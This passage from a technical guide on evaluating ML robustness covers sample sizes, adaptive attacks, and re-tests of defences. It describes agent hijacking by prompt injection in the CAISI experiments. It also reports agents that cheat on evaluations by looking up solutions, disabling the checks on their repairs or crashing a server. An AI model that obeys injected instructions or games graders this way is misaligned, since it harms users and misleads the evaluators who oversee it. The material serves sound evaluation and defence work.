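Close cases depend on the last two entries, the decision rule and the exclusions. Suppose the classifier misreads 64 of the 1,069 signs only in fog and 20 only in clear weather. The measured drop is 4.1 points and its upper limit is 5.5, so the classifier fails. Without a decision rule, the developers could declare a pass based on the 4.1-point drop. They could also discard six of the 64 misread fog photographs as blurred if there were no rule on exclusions, which would lower the upper limit to 4.9.

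Evaluators who keep a protocol only in their own files can't show outsiders when they last edited it. *PREP-Eval*, a 2026 manuscript by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, therefore asks evaluators to *preregister* the plan by submitting it to a repository that date-stamps it. The plan can stay private or go only to a review board. Evaluators may still depart from it, and often need to when a pilot test reveals a problem, but they document each departure and explain it in the final report. *PREP-Eval* cites medicine and psychology, where preregistration tends to reduce false positives, but has no comparable evidence for AI yet. Five of its six worked examples apply the protocol to existing studies, and the sixth is hypothetical.

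### Ordinary sets, matched pairs and contrasting sets

The carmaker's protocol calls for two photographs of each sign. ISO/IEC describe this and two other ways of arranging the data.

An ordinary set (ISO/IEC call it a *common dataset*) is a single collection that represents the domain of use. Evaluators usually combine it with software that applies the perturbation, for example by adding artificial fog to clear photographs. This requires few resources and suits perturbations that software can reproduce faithfully, such as typing errors. It is less suitable for fog, because results on artificial changes predicted results on natural ones poorly in tests by Taori and colleagues.

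A matched pair consists of a normal input and a perturbed input that differ only in the perturbation. The carmaker can photograph a sign from the same spot on a clear day and a foggy one. Pairs suit tests of whether the output stays the same, and they give the most precise estimate of a performance drop. They can be laborious to collect, though evaluators may find some in existing data. The carmaker could search its test cars' recordings for signs the cars passed in both kinds of weather. But it would mostly find signs on busy roads near its test centre, and ISO/IEC require the normal inputs in the pairs to represent the domain of use.

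Two contrasting sets are separate collections of normal and perturbed inputs, which may differ in size and source. Evaluators need them when normal and perturbed inputs don't come in pairs. For example, pairs are scarce when testing a German speech recogniser on Austrian German, because few people natively speak both that and the German of Germany. ISO/IEC require the sets to differ mainly in the property being tested. That is hard to ensure when the recordings come from different places, since the Austrian speakers may also be older or have worse microphones.

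According to ISO/IEC, matched pairs are more commonly used to test individual outputs, and contrasting sets to measure performance drops. An evaluator who can get pairs should use them to measure performance drops as well. The draft also lists cross-validation, in which developers train a network several times on different parts of the data and compare the results. This measures how stable the training method is, but the carmaker wants to know about the one classifier it will install.

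### Covering the domain

Evaluators can look for relevant perturbations top-down, by dividing the domain into parts such as weather, lighting and road conditions and asking what could go wrong in each. They can also work bottom-up from failures in the field. The carmaker would identify fog and low sun with the top-down approach, but might learn about wet lenses only from its test drivers.

Testing perturbations one at a time shows which one causes a loss. ISO/IEC also require tests of combinations, which are necessary because the combined loss isn't always the sum of the separate losses. For example, fog might lower a classifier's score by 3 points and a wet lens by 2, but both together by 12, because the classifier can recognise a sign that is faint or distorted but not one that is both.

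Testing every combination soon requires too many pairs. Four perturbations (fog, wet lens, low sun and dirty signs) can occur in 15 ways, four alone and 11 in combination. At 1,069 pairs for each, the carmaker would need 16,035. It could start with fog and a wet lens together, since damp air causes both, and leave out combinations that rarely occur on the road. The International Network considers it an open question what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise, so the carmaker has to explain its own choices in the protocol.

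Rare parts of the domain need separate attention. Suppose visibility is below 60 metres in only 2% of the foggy conditions that the carmaker's objective covers. A random sample of 1,069 signs would then include about 21 photographs taken in such fog. Even if the classifier misread half of them, its overall accuracy would fall by only one percentage point. The carmaker should therefore collect extra photographs in dense fog, judge them against a separate threshold, and weight them at 2% in any overall figure.

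Evaluators who want a separate verdict for each part of the domain need a full-sized sample for each part. If the carmaker wants one verdict for visibility of 50 to 100 metres and another for 100 to 200, it needs 1,069 pairs for each, assuming the same error rates. Evaluators should also draw the boundaries in advance, because somebody who draws them afterwards can hide a cluster of failures by grouping it with enough easy photographs. ISO/IEC allow evaluators to divide the data into regions but require them to justify the division.

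### Deriving the sample size

The number 1,069 follows from the results the carmaker expects and the errors it will accept. Based on a pilot test, it expects the retrained classifier to read 90 of every 100 signs correctly in both clear weather and fog, 5 only in clear weather, 2 only in fog and 3 in neither. Expected accuracy is therefore 95% in clear weather and 92% in fog, a drop of 3 percentage points, which is 2 points less than the objective allows.

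The carmaker could make two errors. It could pass a classifier whose true drop is 5 points or more, and it limits the probability of this false pass to 5%. It could also fail to pass a classifier that is good enough. The probability of avoiding this second error is the test's *statistical power*. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) defines power more generally as the probability that a test detects a real effect. The carmaker wants 80% power, a common minimum, if the true drop is 3 points.

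To begin the calculation, give each sign a score of 1 if the classifier reads it correctly only in clear weather, −1 if it reads it correctly only in fog, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the drop:

0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03.

The variance measures how much the scores scatter around that average. It is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average:

0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03² = 0.0691.

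With n pairs, the standard error of the measured drop is √(0.0691/n). The measured drop falls more than 1.645 standard errors below the true drop in 5% of repetitions. The carmaker therefore adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured drop to get the one-sided 95% upper limit, and passes the classifier only if this limit is below 5 points. A classifier with a true drop of exactly 5 points passes 5% of the time.

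For the power, suppose the true drop is 3 points. In 80% of repetitions, the measured drop is less than 0.842 standard errors above the true one. The classifier therefore passes at least 80% of the time if

0.03 + 0.842 × SE ≤ 0.05 − 1.645 × SE,

where SE is the standard error. This means that 2.487 standard errors must fit into the 2 points between the expected drop and the threshold. Putting in √(0.0691/n) for the standard error and solving for n gives

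n ≥ 2.487² × 0.0691/0.02² ≈ 1,068.5,

or 1,069 pairs.

Allowing a 5% chance of error is slightly more lenient than the carmaker's earlier rule, which required a two-sided 95% interval to lie entirely above 90% and so allowed only a 2.5% chance of wrongly passing a model. To be as strict as before, the carmaker would replace 1.645 with 1.96 and need 1,357 pairs. The calculation covers only the drop in accuracy. The carmaker checks the separate requirement of 95% accuracy in clear weather on its much larger stock of ordinary photographs.

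Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a formula of the same form for comparing two language models on the same questions. In Miller's example, evaluators need about 969 questions to detect a difference of 3 points with 80% power. The formula gives the number of questions needed to test for any difference, in either direction. If the carmaker entered its own variance and a drop of 3 points, it would get 603 pairs, which is enough to show that fog lowers accuracy, but not that it does so by less than 5 points. The formula has additional terms for models whose answers to the same question vary, and these terms shrink as evaluators repeat each question. They are zero for the carmaker's classifier, which always gives the same answer to the same photograph.

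### Why matching saves photographs

If the carmaker photographed different signs in clear weather and in fog, the scatter of both sets would add up. For a share p, the variance of a single right-or-wrong result is p(1 − p), so the total is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08 = 0.1211.

The same calculation then gives 1,873 photographs in each set, or 3,746 in all. With pairs, the carmaker needs 2,138.

The difference comes from signs that are hard to read in any weather because they are bent or faded. With separate sets, the fog set may include more of these signs, which makes fog look worse than it is. With pairs, a faded sign that the classifier misreads in both conditions scores 0 and doesn't affect the drop. Pairing reduces the variance by twice the *covariance*, which measures how much the two results vary together. The classifier reads 90% of signs correctly in both conditions. If the results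 were unrelated, it would read only 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4% correctly in both. The covariance is therefore 0.90 − 0.874 = 0.026, and the variance is 0.1211 − 2 × 0.026 = 0.0691, as before.

Evaluators who compare two language models usually put the same questions to both anyway, so Miller calls the gain from pairing "free". The carmaker has to pay for it, because its photographers must return to 1,069 places and wait for fog. If a second visit costs more than finding a new sign, two larger sets of different signs may be cheaper, but then the carmaker has to make sure that the signs in both sets are equally old and dirty.

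### When the expectations are wrong

The carmaker had to guess the error rates, and the sample size is sensitive to them.

| Misread only in fog | Misread only in clear weather | Drop | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 2 points | 410 |
| 3% | 0% | 3 points | 450 |
| 5% | 2% | 3 points | 1,069 |
| 7.6% | 4.6% | 3 points | 1,873 |
| 6% | 2% | 4 points | 4,850 |

The three rows with a drop of 3 points all have 95% accuracy in clear weather and 92% in fog. They differ in the share of signs that are read correctly in one condition but not the other. A formula in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*, an article about medical tests, limits this share to between 3% and 12.2% for these accuracies. At the upper limit, the results in the two conditions are unrelated and matching saves nothing.

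The expected drop in accuracy affects the sample size even more. The old classifier misread 6% of signs in fog but not in clear weather, and 2% in clear weather but not in fog, a drop of 4 points. At those rates, the carmaker would need 4,850 pairs. Halving the distance between the expected drop and the threshold from 2 points to 1 quadruples the sample size, even if the scatter stays the same.

A pilot test narrows the range of plausible drops in accuracy only a little. If the carmaker's pilot covers 200 signs, with 10 misread only in fog and 4 only in clear weather, the estimated drop is 3 points with a standard error of 1.9, so the true drop could easily be 2 or 4 points. Card and colleagues recommend calculating the power for a range of plausible values. When comparing language models, they found that results on development data predicted the differences on test data almost perfectly,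 but this works only if the development and test data come from the same source. The carmaker can't estimate errors in fog from clear-weather data, so its pilot must include data collected in real fog.

The carmaker can also correct the sample size during the test. In the medical article, it is recalculated mid-study from blinded data. The carmaker could similarly have someone count the disagreements after the first 400 pairs without revealing how many went each way. If the evaluators also look at the drop itself, or plan several rounds of testing, they need a larger sample to keep the risk of a false pass at 5%.

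The formula also assumes that the items are independent, so the 1,069 pairs must come from 1,069 different signs. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large. Since the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items, evaluators would need about nine times as many questions, grouped in the same way, to offset that increase.

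A complicated analysis may have no formula, in which case Card and colleagues use simulation. A computer generates thousands of artificial data sets with the assumed error rates and applies the planned analysis to each. The power is the share of data sets in which the analysis detects the effect. Evaluators who expect no failures at all need a different calculation, because the scatter in the formula would be zero.

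### What an underpowered test looks like

A test with too few items is usually inconclusive. With 200 pairs and a true drop of 3 points, the carmaker's classifier would pass only about 30% of the time. If the measured drop were also 3 points, the upper limit would be 6.1 points. The carmaker might then conclude that the classifier isn't robust and retrain it unnecessarily.

The occasional pass would also be misleading. With 200 pairs, the classifier passes only if the measured drop happens to be about 2 points or less, so a carmaker that published only its passes would understate the effect of fog. Card and colleagues describe the same distortion in comparisons between models, where small tests produce a *significant* difference (one that would be unlikely if the models were equally good) mainly when chance has exaggerated it.

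"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" found that underpowered tests were common in research on language models. WNLI, a test in the popular GLUE collection, had 147 items. Researchers could reliably detect an improvement on the best existing model only if it was at least an estimated 5.26 points, while the improvements that papers claimed averaged 1.72 points. Across the claims examined, an estimated 46% of comparisons had adequate power. These figures describe models and papers from 2020, but a test with 147 items would be no more precise today.

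Low power is most dangerous when evaluators look for a significant drop and treat its absence as robustness. Suppose the carmaker tests 100 signs, and the classifier misreads 5 only in fog and 2 only in clear weather. McNemar's test compares these counts:

(5 − 2)²/(5 + 2) ≈ 1.3.

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the carmaker could truthfully report that fog had no significant effect, even though the upper limit for the drop is 7.3 points. With 1,069 pairs and the same error rates, McNemar's test would give about 14, which is significant, but the upper limit would be 4.3 points and the classifier would meet its objective. A carmaker that accepted classifiers only if they showed no significant drop would therefore accept this one after the smaller test and reject it after the larger one.

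## Running tests that are hard enough

A large sample doesn't make up for a weak attack. In the earlier example of an invented carmaker's sticker test, the classifier read 950 of 1,000 signs correctly without stickers and misread 300 of those 950 with them. Suppose the evaluators tried 20 sticker placements on each sign. The classifier read the other 650 signs correctly with all 20, but better placements might have made it misread some of those too.

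### Why a failed attack proves little

A single successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, if the attack stayed within the threat model and the evaluators scored it correctly. A failed attack means either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe this asymmetry in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* for defences, the measures that developers add to make a model resist attacks. Developers have to show that no attack can get past their defence, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

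The usual measure is *robust accuracy*, the share of items that the model gets right under every perturbation that the threat model allows. For n items it is

R = (1/n) Σ min cᵢ(δ),

where cᵢ(δ) is 1 if the model gets item i right under perturbation δ and 0 otherwise, and the minimum is over all allowed perturbations. Evaluators can try only a few of these. Even if stickers fitted in only 100 positions on a sign, there would be 161,700 ways to place three of them, and 20 placements are about 0.01% of that. The minimum over some perturbations can't be lower than the minimum over all of them, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value. In the sticker test it is 65%, and further placements can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

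Formal proofs provide a lower bound on robustness. If analysts could prove that 400 of the signs withstand any placement, the true figure would lie between 40% and 65%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that these lower bounds are often far below the true value, which is generally infeasible to compute exactly. Both bounds apply to the 1,000 signs in the test. Extending them to all the signs in the country adds a sampling uncertainty of about 3 percentage points either way.

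Evaluators can tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy by running several different attacks and counting a sign as defeated if any of them succeeds. Suppose two methods of choosing placements each defeat 200 of the 950 signs, and 100 signs are defeated by both. Robust accuracy is 75% under either method alone, but 65% when the results are combined. The lower figure is the relevant one because an attacker can choose whichever method works on a given sign.

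The carmaker also needs to justify the limit of 20 placements. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to restrict an attacker's computing power artificially. A vandal may get only one chance at a roadside sign, but with a copy of the classifier could try thousands of placements at home first. The carmaker can reasonably limit what the attacker does on the road, but it needs a reason to limit the attempts at home. Its threat model assumes that the vandal knows nothing about the classifier, whereas Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the system works, since developers can't count on keeping the workings of a defence secret.

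### Three rounds of re-tested defences

Many attacks on image classifiers follow the *gradient*, which indicates how to change each pixel to increase the model's error fastest. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the inputs that fool the model, so the attack fails and the model looks robust.

Athalye and colleagues looked for this problem in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The defences' developers claimed, without a mathematical proof, that each withstood an attacker who knew the whole model. Seven relied on useless gradients, and the researchers defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two were forms of *adversarial training*, in which developers train the model on attacked inputs. The researchers could not refute the claims for these two, but the claims were modest, with robust accuracy of 47% for one and 15% for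 the other, at different perturbation sizes.

Athalye and colleagues concluded that every new defence needs to be tested with an *adaptive attack*, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. If developers then change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack.

Developers took up the advice to use adaptive attacks, but their tests were often still too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested 13 recent defences, almost all of which had undergone such a test, and used existing techniques to bring the accuracy of every one well below the claimed figure. Developers had often reused an adaptive attack on an earlier defence without changing it to suit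 their own. The developers of 12 of the defences acknowledged that the new attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth didn't reply.

In the third round, which concerned language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model processes. Researchers typically test such defences with fixed collections of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs and little computing power. The developers of most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* used adaptive attacks and reported success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

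The table gives one or two examples from each round. The first three rows show accuracy under attack, which falls when the attack improves, and the last shows the attack success rate, which rises.

| Re-test | Defence | Measure | Original figure | Re-tested figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | Random resizing and padding of images | Accuracy | 32.8% | 0% |
| Athalye and colleagues | PixelDefend | Accuracy | 46% | 9% |
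| Tramèr and colleagues | k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Accuracy | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign | Attack success | 2% | 96% |

Nasr and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. Against a defence called MELON, their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% with it. In a competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers succeeded in every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans because it pools many people's efforts, but real attackers can do the same.

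These rounds don't establish what share of all defences would fail. The researchers chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and Nicholas Carlini was an author of all three studies. Nasr and colleagues also allowed themselves a lot of computing power, so their results show that attackers can defeat the defences but not what resources they would need. They still see some use for filters that block unsophisticated attacks. Despite the studies' limits, the corrections are so large and consistently in one direction that a buyer should not rely on a developer's own figure until someone else has seriously tried to break the defence.

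### What standard attack suites solved and what they miss

Part of the problem was that researchers had to tune each attack by hand. The most popular attack, projected gradient descent, changes the image in small steps to increase the model's error, and it can miss inputs that fool the model if the step size is badly chosen. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that needs no such tuning. Three of them use the model's gradients and the fourth only queries the model. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed to fool the model, so an image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

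Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. With a version that used slightly more computation, they measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for every model but one. With the standard version, robust accuracy was more than 10% below the reported figure for 13 models. They had not adapted the attacks to any of these models, so the original evaluations had missed weaknesses that a routine test could find.

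RobustBench is a public ranking of models based on AutoAttack. The organisers test every model themselves, using the same attacks and perturbation limits. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but criticises it for leaving out ordinary models, so readers can't see how much a defence lowers normal accuracy.

To keep the ranking reliable, Croce and colleagues excluded models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices while classifying, and models that run their own search for each input. Such models often defeat standard attacks without being more robust, so running AutoAttack on them may overestimate their robustness. The software flags signs of an unreliable result, and the ranking has a separate column for lower robustness figures from other people's attacks.

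Attacks can fail even on permitted models. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) applied two of AutoAttack's four attacks to six published defences, five of them from RobustBench. When they removed the limit on the perturbation, both attacks still failed on some images for every model. Those failures must come from the attacks, because an attacker without limits can replace the image with a picture of something else. The true robust accuracy may therefore be lower than the accuracy measured with these two attacks, though the other two in the suite might find some of the adversarial examples they missed.

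A suite also covers only the perturbations that its designers chose. AutoAttack makes small changes to pixels, so the carmaker can't learn much from it about stickers, which completely change a small part of the sign. Nasr and colleagues say that language models have no equally reliable suite, and their own automated attacks were less dependable than those for images. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. Failing it is enough to show that a model is weak, but a model that passes still needs an adaptive attack. The adaptive attack is more necessary when developers have tuned a defence until it passes a public suite.

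### The CAISI agent-hijacking experiments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST centre that produced AI 800-2 and has since changed its name, measured how much difference new attacks make when tested on the same model. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025, updated December 2025) concerns *agent hijacking*, a prompt injection in which an attacker puts instructions in an email, file or website so that an agent that reads it carries out a harmful task.

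CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack, and banking. In each scenario, the agent comes across data containing the attack while working on a user's legitimate task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agents ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, one of the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks until then.

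The strongest of the known attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the user tasks in the workspace setting. They tested these attacks on other tasks from the same setting, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. Because the test tasks were separate, the increase can't have come merely from tuning the attacks to those tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know exactly where an agent will operate.

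The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. An evaluator who only reran the old test would have measured that improvement and missed the larger weakness. The carmaker faces the same risk if it retrains its classifier on last year's stickers and then tests it with those same stickers.

CAISI also measured the effect of repeating attacks. Across five harmful tasks, ranging from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The increase would have been larger if every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, so some tasks must have been much harder for the attacker than others. The 11% and 81% come from a different set of tasks, so evaluators shouldn't combine the two increases.

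### Checks that expose a weak attack

Evaluators can often detect a weak attack without knowing how to build a better one, because some results are impossible if the attack works properly.

- **Success should not fall as the permitted perturbation grows.** If stickers defeat 25% of signs when the attacker may use two and only 20% when the attacker may use three, the search for placements is faulty. An attacker with three stickers can always leave one unused.
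- **An unlimited perturbation should always succeed.** The evaluators could cover a 30 sign with a sticker that shows an 80 sign. If the classifier still answers "30", the test program may be sending it the original photograph.
- **More effort should help until the result levels off.** Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps. If this increases the success rate, the original number was too small.
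- **A known-weak model should fail.** The evaluators can attack a version without the defence, a defence that others have already broken, or a model that they made weak on purpose.
- **An attacker with more knowledge should do at least as well as one with less.** The same applies to a directed search compared with random guessing.

Published evaluations have failed these checks. The paper that introduced thermometer encoding, one of the defences from 2018, reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but only 67% on inputs generated using a different model. The better-informed attacker did worse, which was a warning that the main attack was faulty. Athalye and colleagues later reduced the accuracy to 30%.

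*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes a similar case. In the original evaluation of the defence AI-Guardian, the attack success rate sometimes fell as the permitted perturbation grew. It also stayed below 15%, although the checks require it to approach 100%. In the re-test, attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 0%.

Pintor and colleagues turned such checks into six indicators that software can compute during an attack that follows gradients.

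| Indicator | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | The attack has no direction to follow |
| The model's error changes sharply after tiny changes to the input | The gradient points in misleading directions |
| The attack finds an input that fools the model but returns another that doesn't | The program discards its own success |
| The search is still making progress when it stops | The attack needs more steps or a different step size |
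| The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | The stand-in lacks part of the defence |
| The attack fails without any limit on the perturbation | The search is stuck |

The third fault was in the four most widely used software libraries for such attacks, so even careful evaluators who used standard tools could have overstated robust accuracy. The fourth affected the evaluation of a defence that combined several models. Its developers had run an attack for only 10 steps, which left accuracy at 48%. When Pintor and colleagues ran it for 100 steps, accuracy fell to 0%. For another defence, defensive distillation, repairing the gradient reduced accuracy from 95% to 1%.

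They also tried the indicators on two evaluations that they considered sound, one of an undefended model and one of an adversarially trained model. None of the indicators gave a warning, and the adversarially trained model's accuracy stayed at 48%. This is some evidence that the indicators don't give warnings indiscriminately, but two evaluations are too few to show how often they give false ones. Each evaluation in the study used only 100 images.

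A lack of warning signs doesn't prove that a model is robust. Researchers had begun to treat five signs from Athalye and colleagues as a conclusive test for useless gradients, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every case. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn that an ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their own checklist, and that some of the strongest defences don't satisfy all of them. The checks can show that an attack was weak, but evaluators still need to work out what might defeat the particular model and try it.

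### Faults of the test system

Even when an attack is good enough, bugs in the software around it can make a model look safer than it is. CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo and fixed various bugs in its scenarios before relying on it. Suppose an attack tries to make an agent email a confidential file, but the simulated email program crashes. The attack success rate will be zero for every agent. Evaluators can detect this fault by directly instructing an agent to send the file. They should also check how often the agent completes its legitimate tasks when there is no attack, because an agent that can't complete any task will also have an attack success rate of zero.

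Scoring can count failed attacks as successes and miss real successes. Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic judges are themselves machine-learning models, so an attack may fool the judge instead of the model under test. They therefore checked by hand the attacks that were scored as successes. This removes false successes but doesn't recover real ones that the judge missed, so evaluators should also inspect a sample of the attacks scored as failures.

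An agent can also exploit flaws in the test. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. The paper distinguishes *solution contamination*, in which the model gets access to the answer, from *grader gaming*, in which the model satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

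They used software to search the records of past tests and found both kinds in CAISI's own evaluations. In Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, models succeeded by searching the internet for solutions in at least 0.3% of the records. In SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair software, they succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% and by disabling the checks meant to test the repair in at least 0.2%. The highest figure, 4.8%, came from an internal benchmark in which models were supposed to exploit a particular vulnerability but crashed the server instead. All four figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

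Cheating can distort a robustness test even if it is equally common under both conditions. Suppose an agent solves 60% of tasks in their usual wording and 50% when evaluators reword them, a drop of 10 points. If it could look up the answers to half of the tasks it would otherwise fail, its scores would rise to 80% and 75%. The drop would shrink to 5 points, although the agent would be no better at understanding reworded tasks. Hamin and Edelman recommend reading the records of what agents did, closing loopholes, and telling the model clearly what it may and may not do. Even then, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

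## Measuring variation between repeated runs

Even when the attack is strong and the software works, evaluators who repeat a test may get a different result, and the size of the difference depends on what they repeat. If the invented carmaker passes the same fog photographs through its classifier twice, it gets the same score, because the classifier always gives the same answer to the same photograph. If it photographs other signs, the score changes a little. If it trains the classifier again on the same data, the score may change a lot, even though the method is the same.

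### Which claim needs which repeat

| Source of variation | What evaluators repeat | Claim that needs this repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Training, with a new seed | This training method produces robust models |
| Sampled outputs | The same item, put to the same model | This agent succeeds at this rate, or does so consistently |
| Random perturbation | The same item with a new fog pattern or rewording | The model withstands this kind of perturbation, not just these examples |
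| Attack restarts | The whole attack, from new starting points | This attack succeeds at this rate |
| Judge | The scoring of the same responses | The success rate doesn't depend on the judge's random choices |
| Choice of items | The test, on new items from the same source | The result also holds for similar items |

The training seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order in which the model sees its examples.

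Repeating a test averages out only the variation from factors that change between repeats. If the carmaker's software adds the same fog pattern to every photograph, testing 10,000 photographs won't show how well the classifier handles other patterns. Scoring the same responses twice reveals a judge's random inconsistencies, but not an error it makes every time, such as mistaking polite refusals for compliance.

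Many attacks begin at a random point, and evaluators keep the best result from several starts. These starts are part of the attack, so averaging their results understates what the attacker can do, and adding more starts makes the attack stronger. To measure how much the result of a ten-start attack varies, evaluators have to run all ten starts again.

### Claims about a training method

The carmaker only has to test the particular classifier it will install, but a developer who claims that a training method makes classifiers robust to fog has to train several.

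In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They examined such processes in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record analysis using *stress tests*, which use inputs chosen for their practical importance. Models that differed only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, did equally well on ordinary tests but performed differently on the stress tests.

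In an underspecified process, the data don't determine everything the model learns, so one seed may produce a model that handles fog while the next doesn't. A fault in the data is a different problem. D'Amour and colleagues mention a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink did predict the diagnosis in the training data, so another model trained on those pictures would probably learn to rely on it too. The study predates today's language models, but developers still need to know which problem they have, because only underspecification shows up as differences between retrained models.

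Suppose a developer trains the invented classifier with five seeds. All five versions classify 95% of signs correctly in clear weather, and in fog they classify 92%, 89%, 91%, 86% and 92% correctly. The average in fog is 90% and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is 2.5 points. The standard error of the average is 2.5/√5 ≈ 1.1 points. With only five values, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, so it runs from 86.8% to 93.2%. A developer who had trained only the first version would have reported 92% for the method. Because all five versions were tested on the same photographs, the interval doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of signs.

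Researchers who compare training methods often leave this variation out. An earlier study estimated that 86% of medical-imaging classification papers ran a more than 5% risk of falsely claiming that their method was better, but the estimate didn't include variation between seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation in a simulation it describes as preliminary, and finds that researchers then need stronger evidence to claim an improvement.

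### Consistency measured apart from accuracy

A language model can produce different outcomes on the same item without any retraining. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the study behind Princeton University's comment to NIST. The comment covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and the study's later conference version covers 15 models, the newest from mid-2026.

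The agents attempted each task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web research and file handling, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after a check for errors. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero. At that setting, the remaining variation came from technical causes such as rounding differences that depend on how busy the provider's servers are. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran on the provider's default settings.

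If p̂ₜ is the share of the five attempts at task t that succeed, and T the number of tasks, *outcome consistency* is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

A task contributes 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of solving each task has the same accuracy on average but scores about 0.23. Developers can identify the tasks the first agent fails and either fix the failures or exclude those tasks, but users of the second agent can't tell in advance when it will fail.

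The formula has two weaknesses. It overstates consistency because it uses only five attempts per task. A task with a true success rate of 50% should contribute 0, but contributes 0.2 on average. The score also depends partly on accuracy, although the researchers intend it to be independent. An agent with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81, however randomly its failures are spread.

To test robustness, the researchers gave the agents the same tasks under three kinds of change. They had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed formats, for example by renaming data fields. They divided the accuracy under each change by the normal accuracy and capped the ratio at 1. The cap makes agents look slightly less robust than they are. Even if a change has no effect, some ratios will fall below 1 and others above it by chance, and the cap lowers only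 those above.

Outcome consistency was low for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Format changes and tool failures did little harm to most models. Rewording hardly affected most of the leading models on τ-bench but caused marked drops for several on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search. The researchers used only one agent program per benchmark, and 26 tasks are too few to rank agents that are close together. Readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation of an earlier preprint, so scores quoted from that version may be wrong.

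### These tasks or tasks like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's accuracy on a fixed set of items, while *generalized accuracy* is its accuracy on all potential items similar to those in the set. A company that wants to automate exactly 40 procedures needs to know the model's benchmark accuracy on those procedures. The carmaker needs to know generalized accuracy, because its cars will pass signs that are not in the test.

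The two quantities usually have nearly the same estimate but different uncertainty. In an invented test, an agent attempts 40 tasks five times each and succeeds in 40 of the 200 attempts, or 20%. The variance of a single result is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose half of this variance, 0.08, is between tasks, because some are harder than others, and half is between attempts at the same task. This would happen if the agent succeeded 60% of the time on a third of such tasks and never on the rest.

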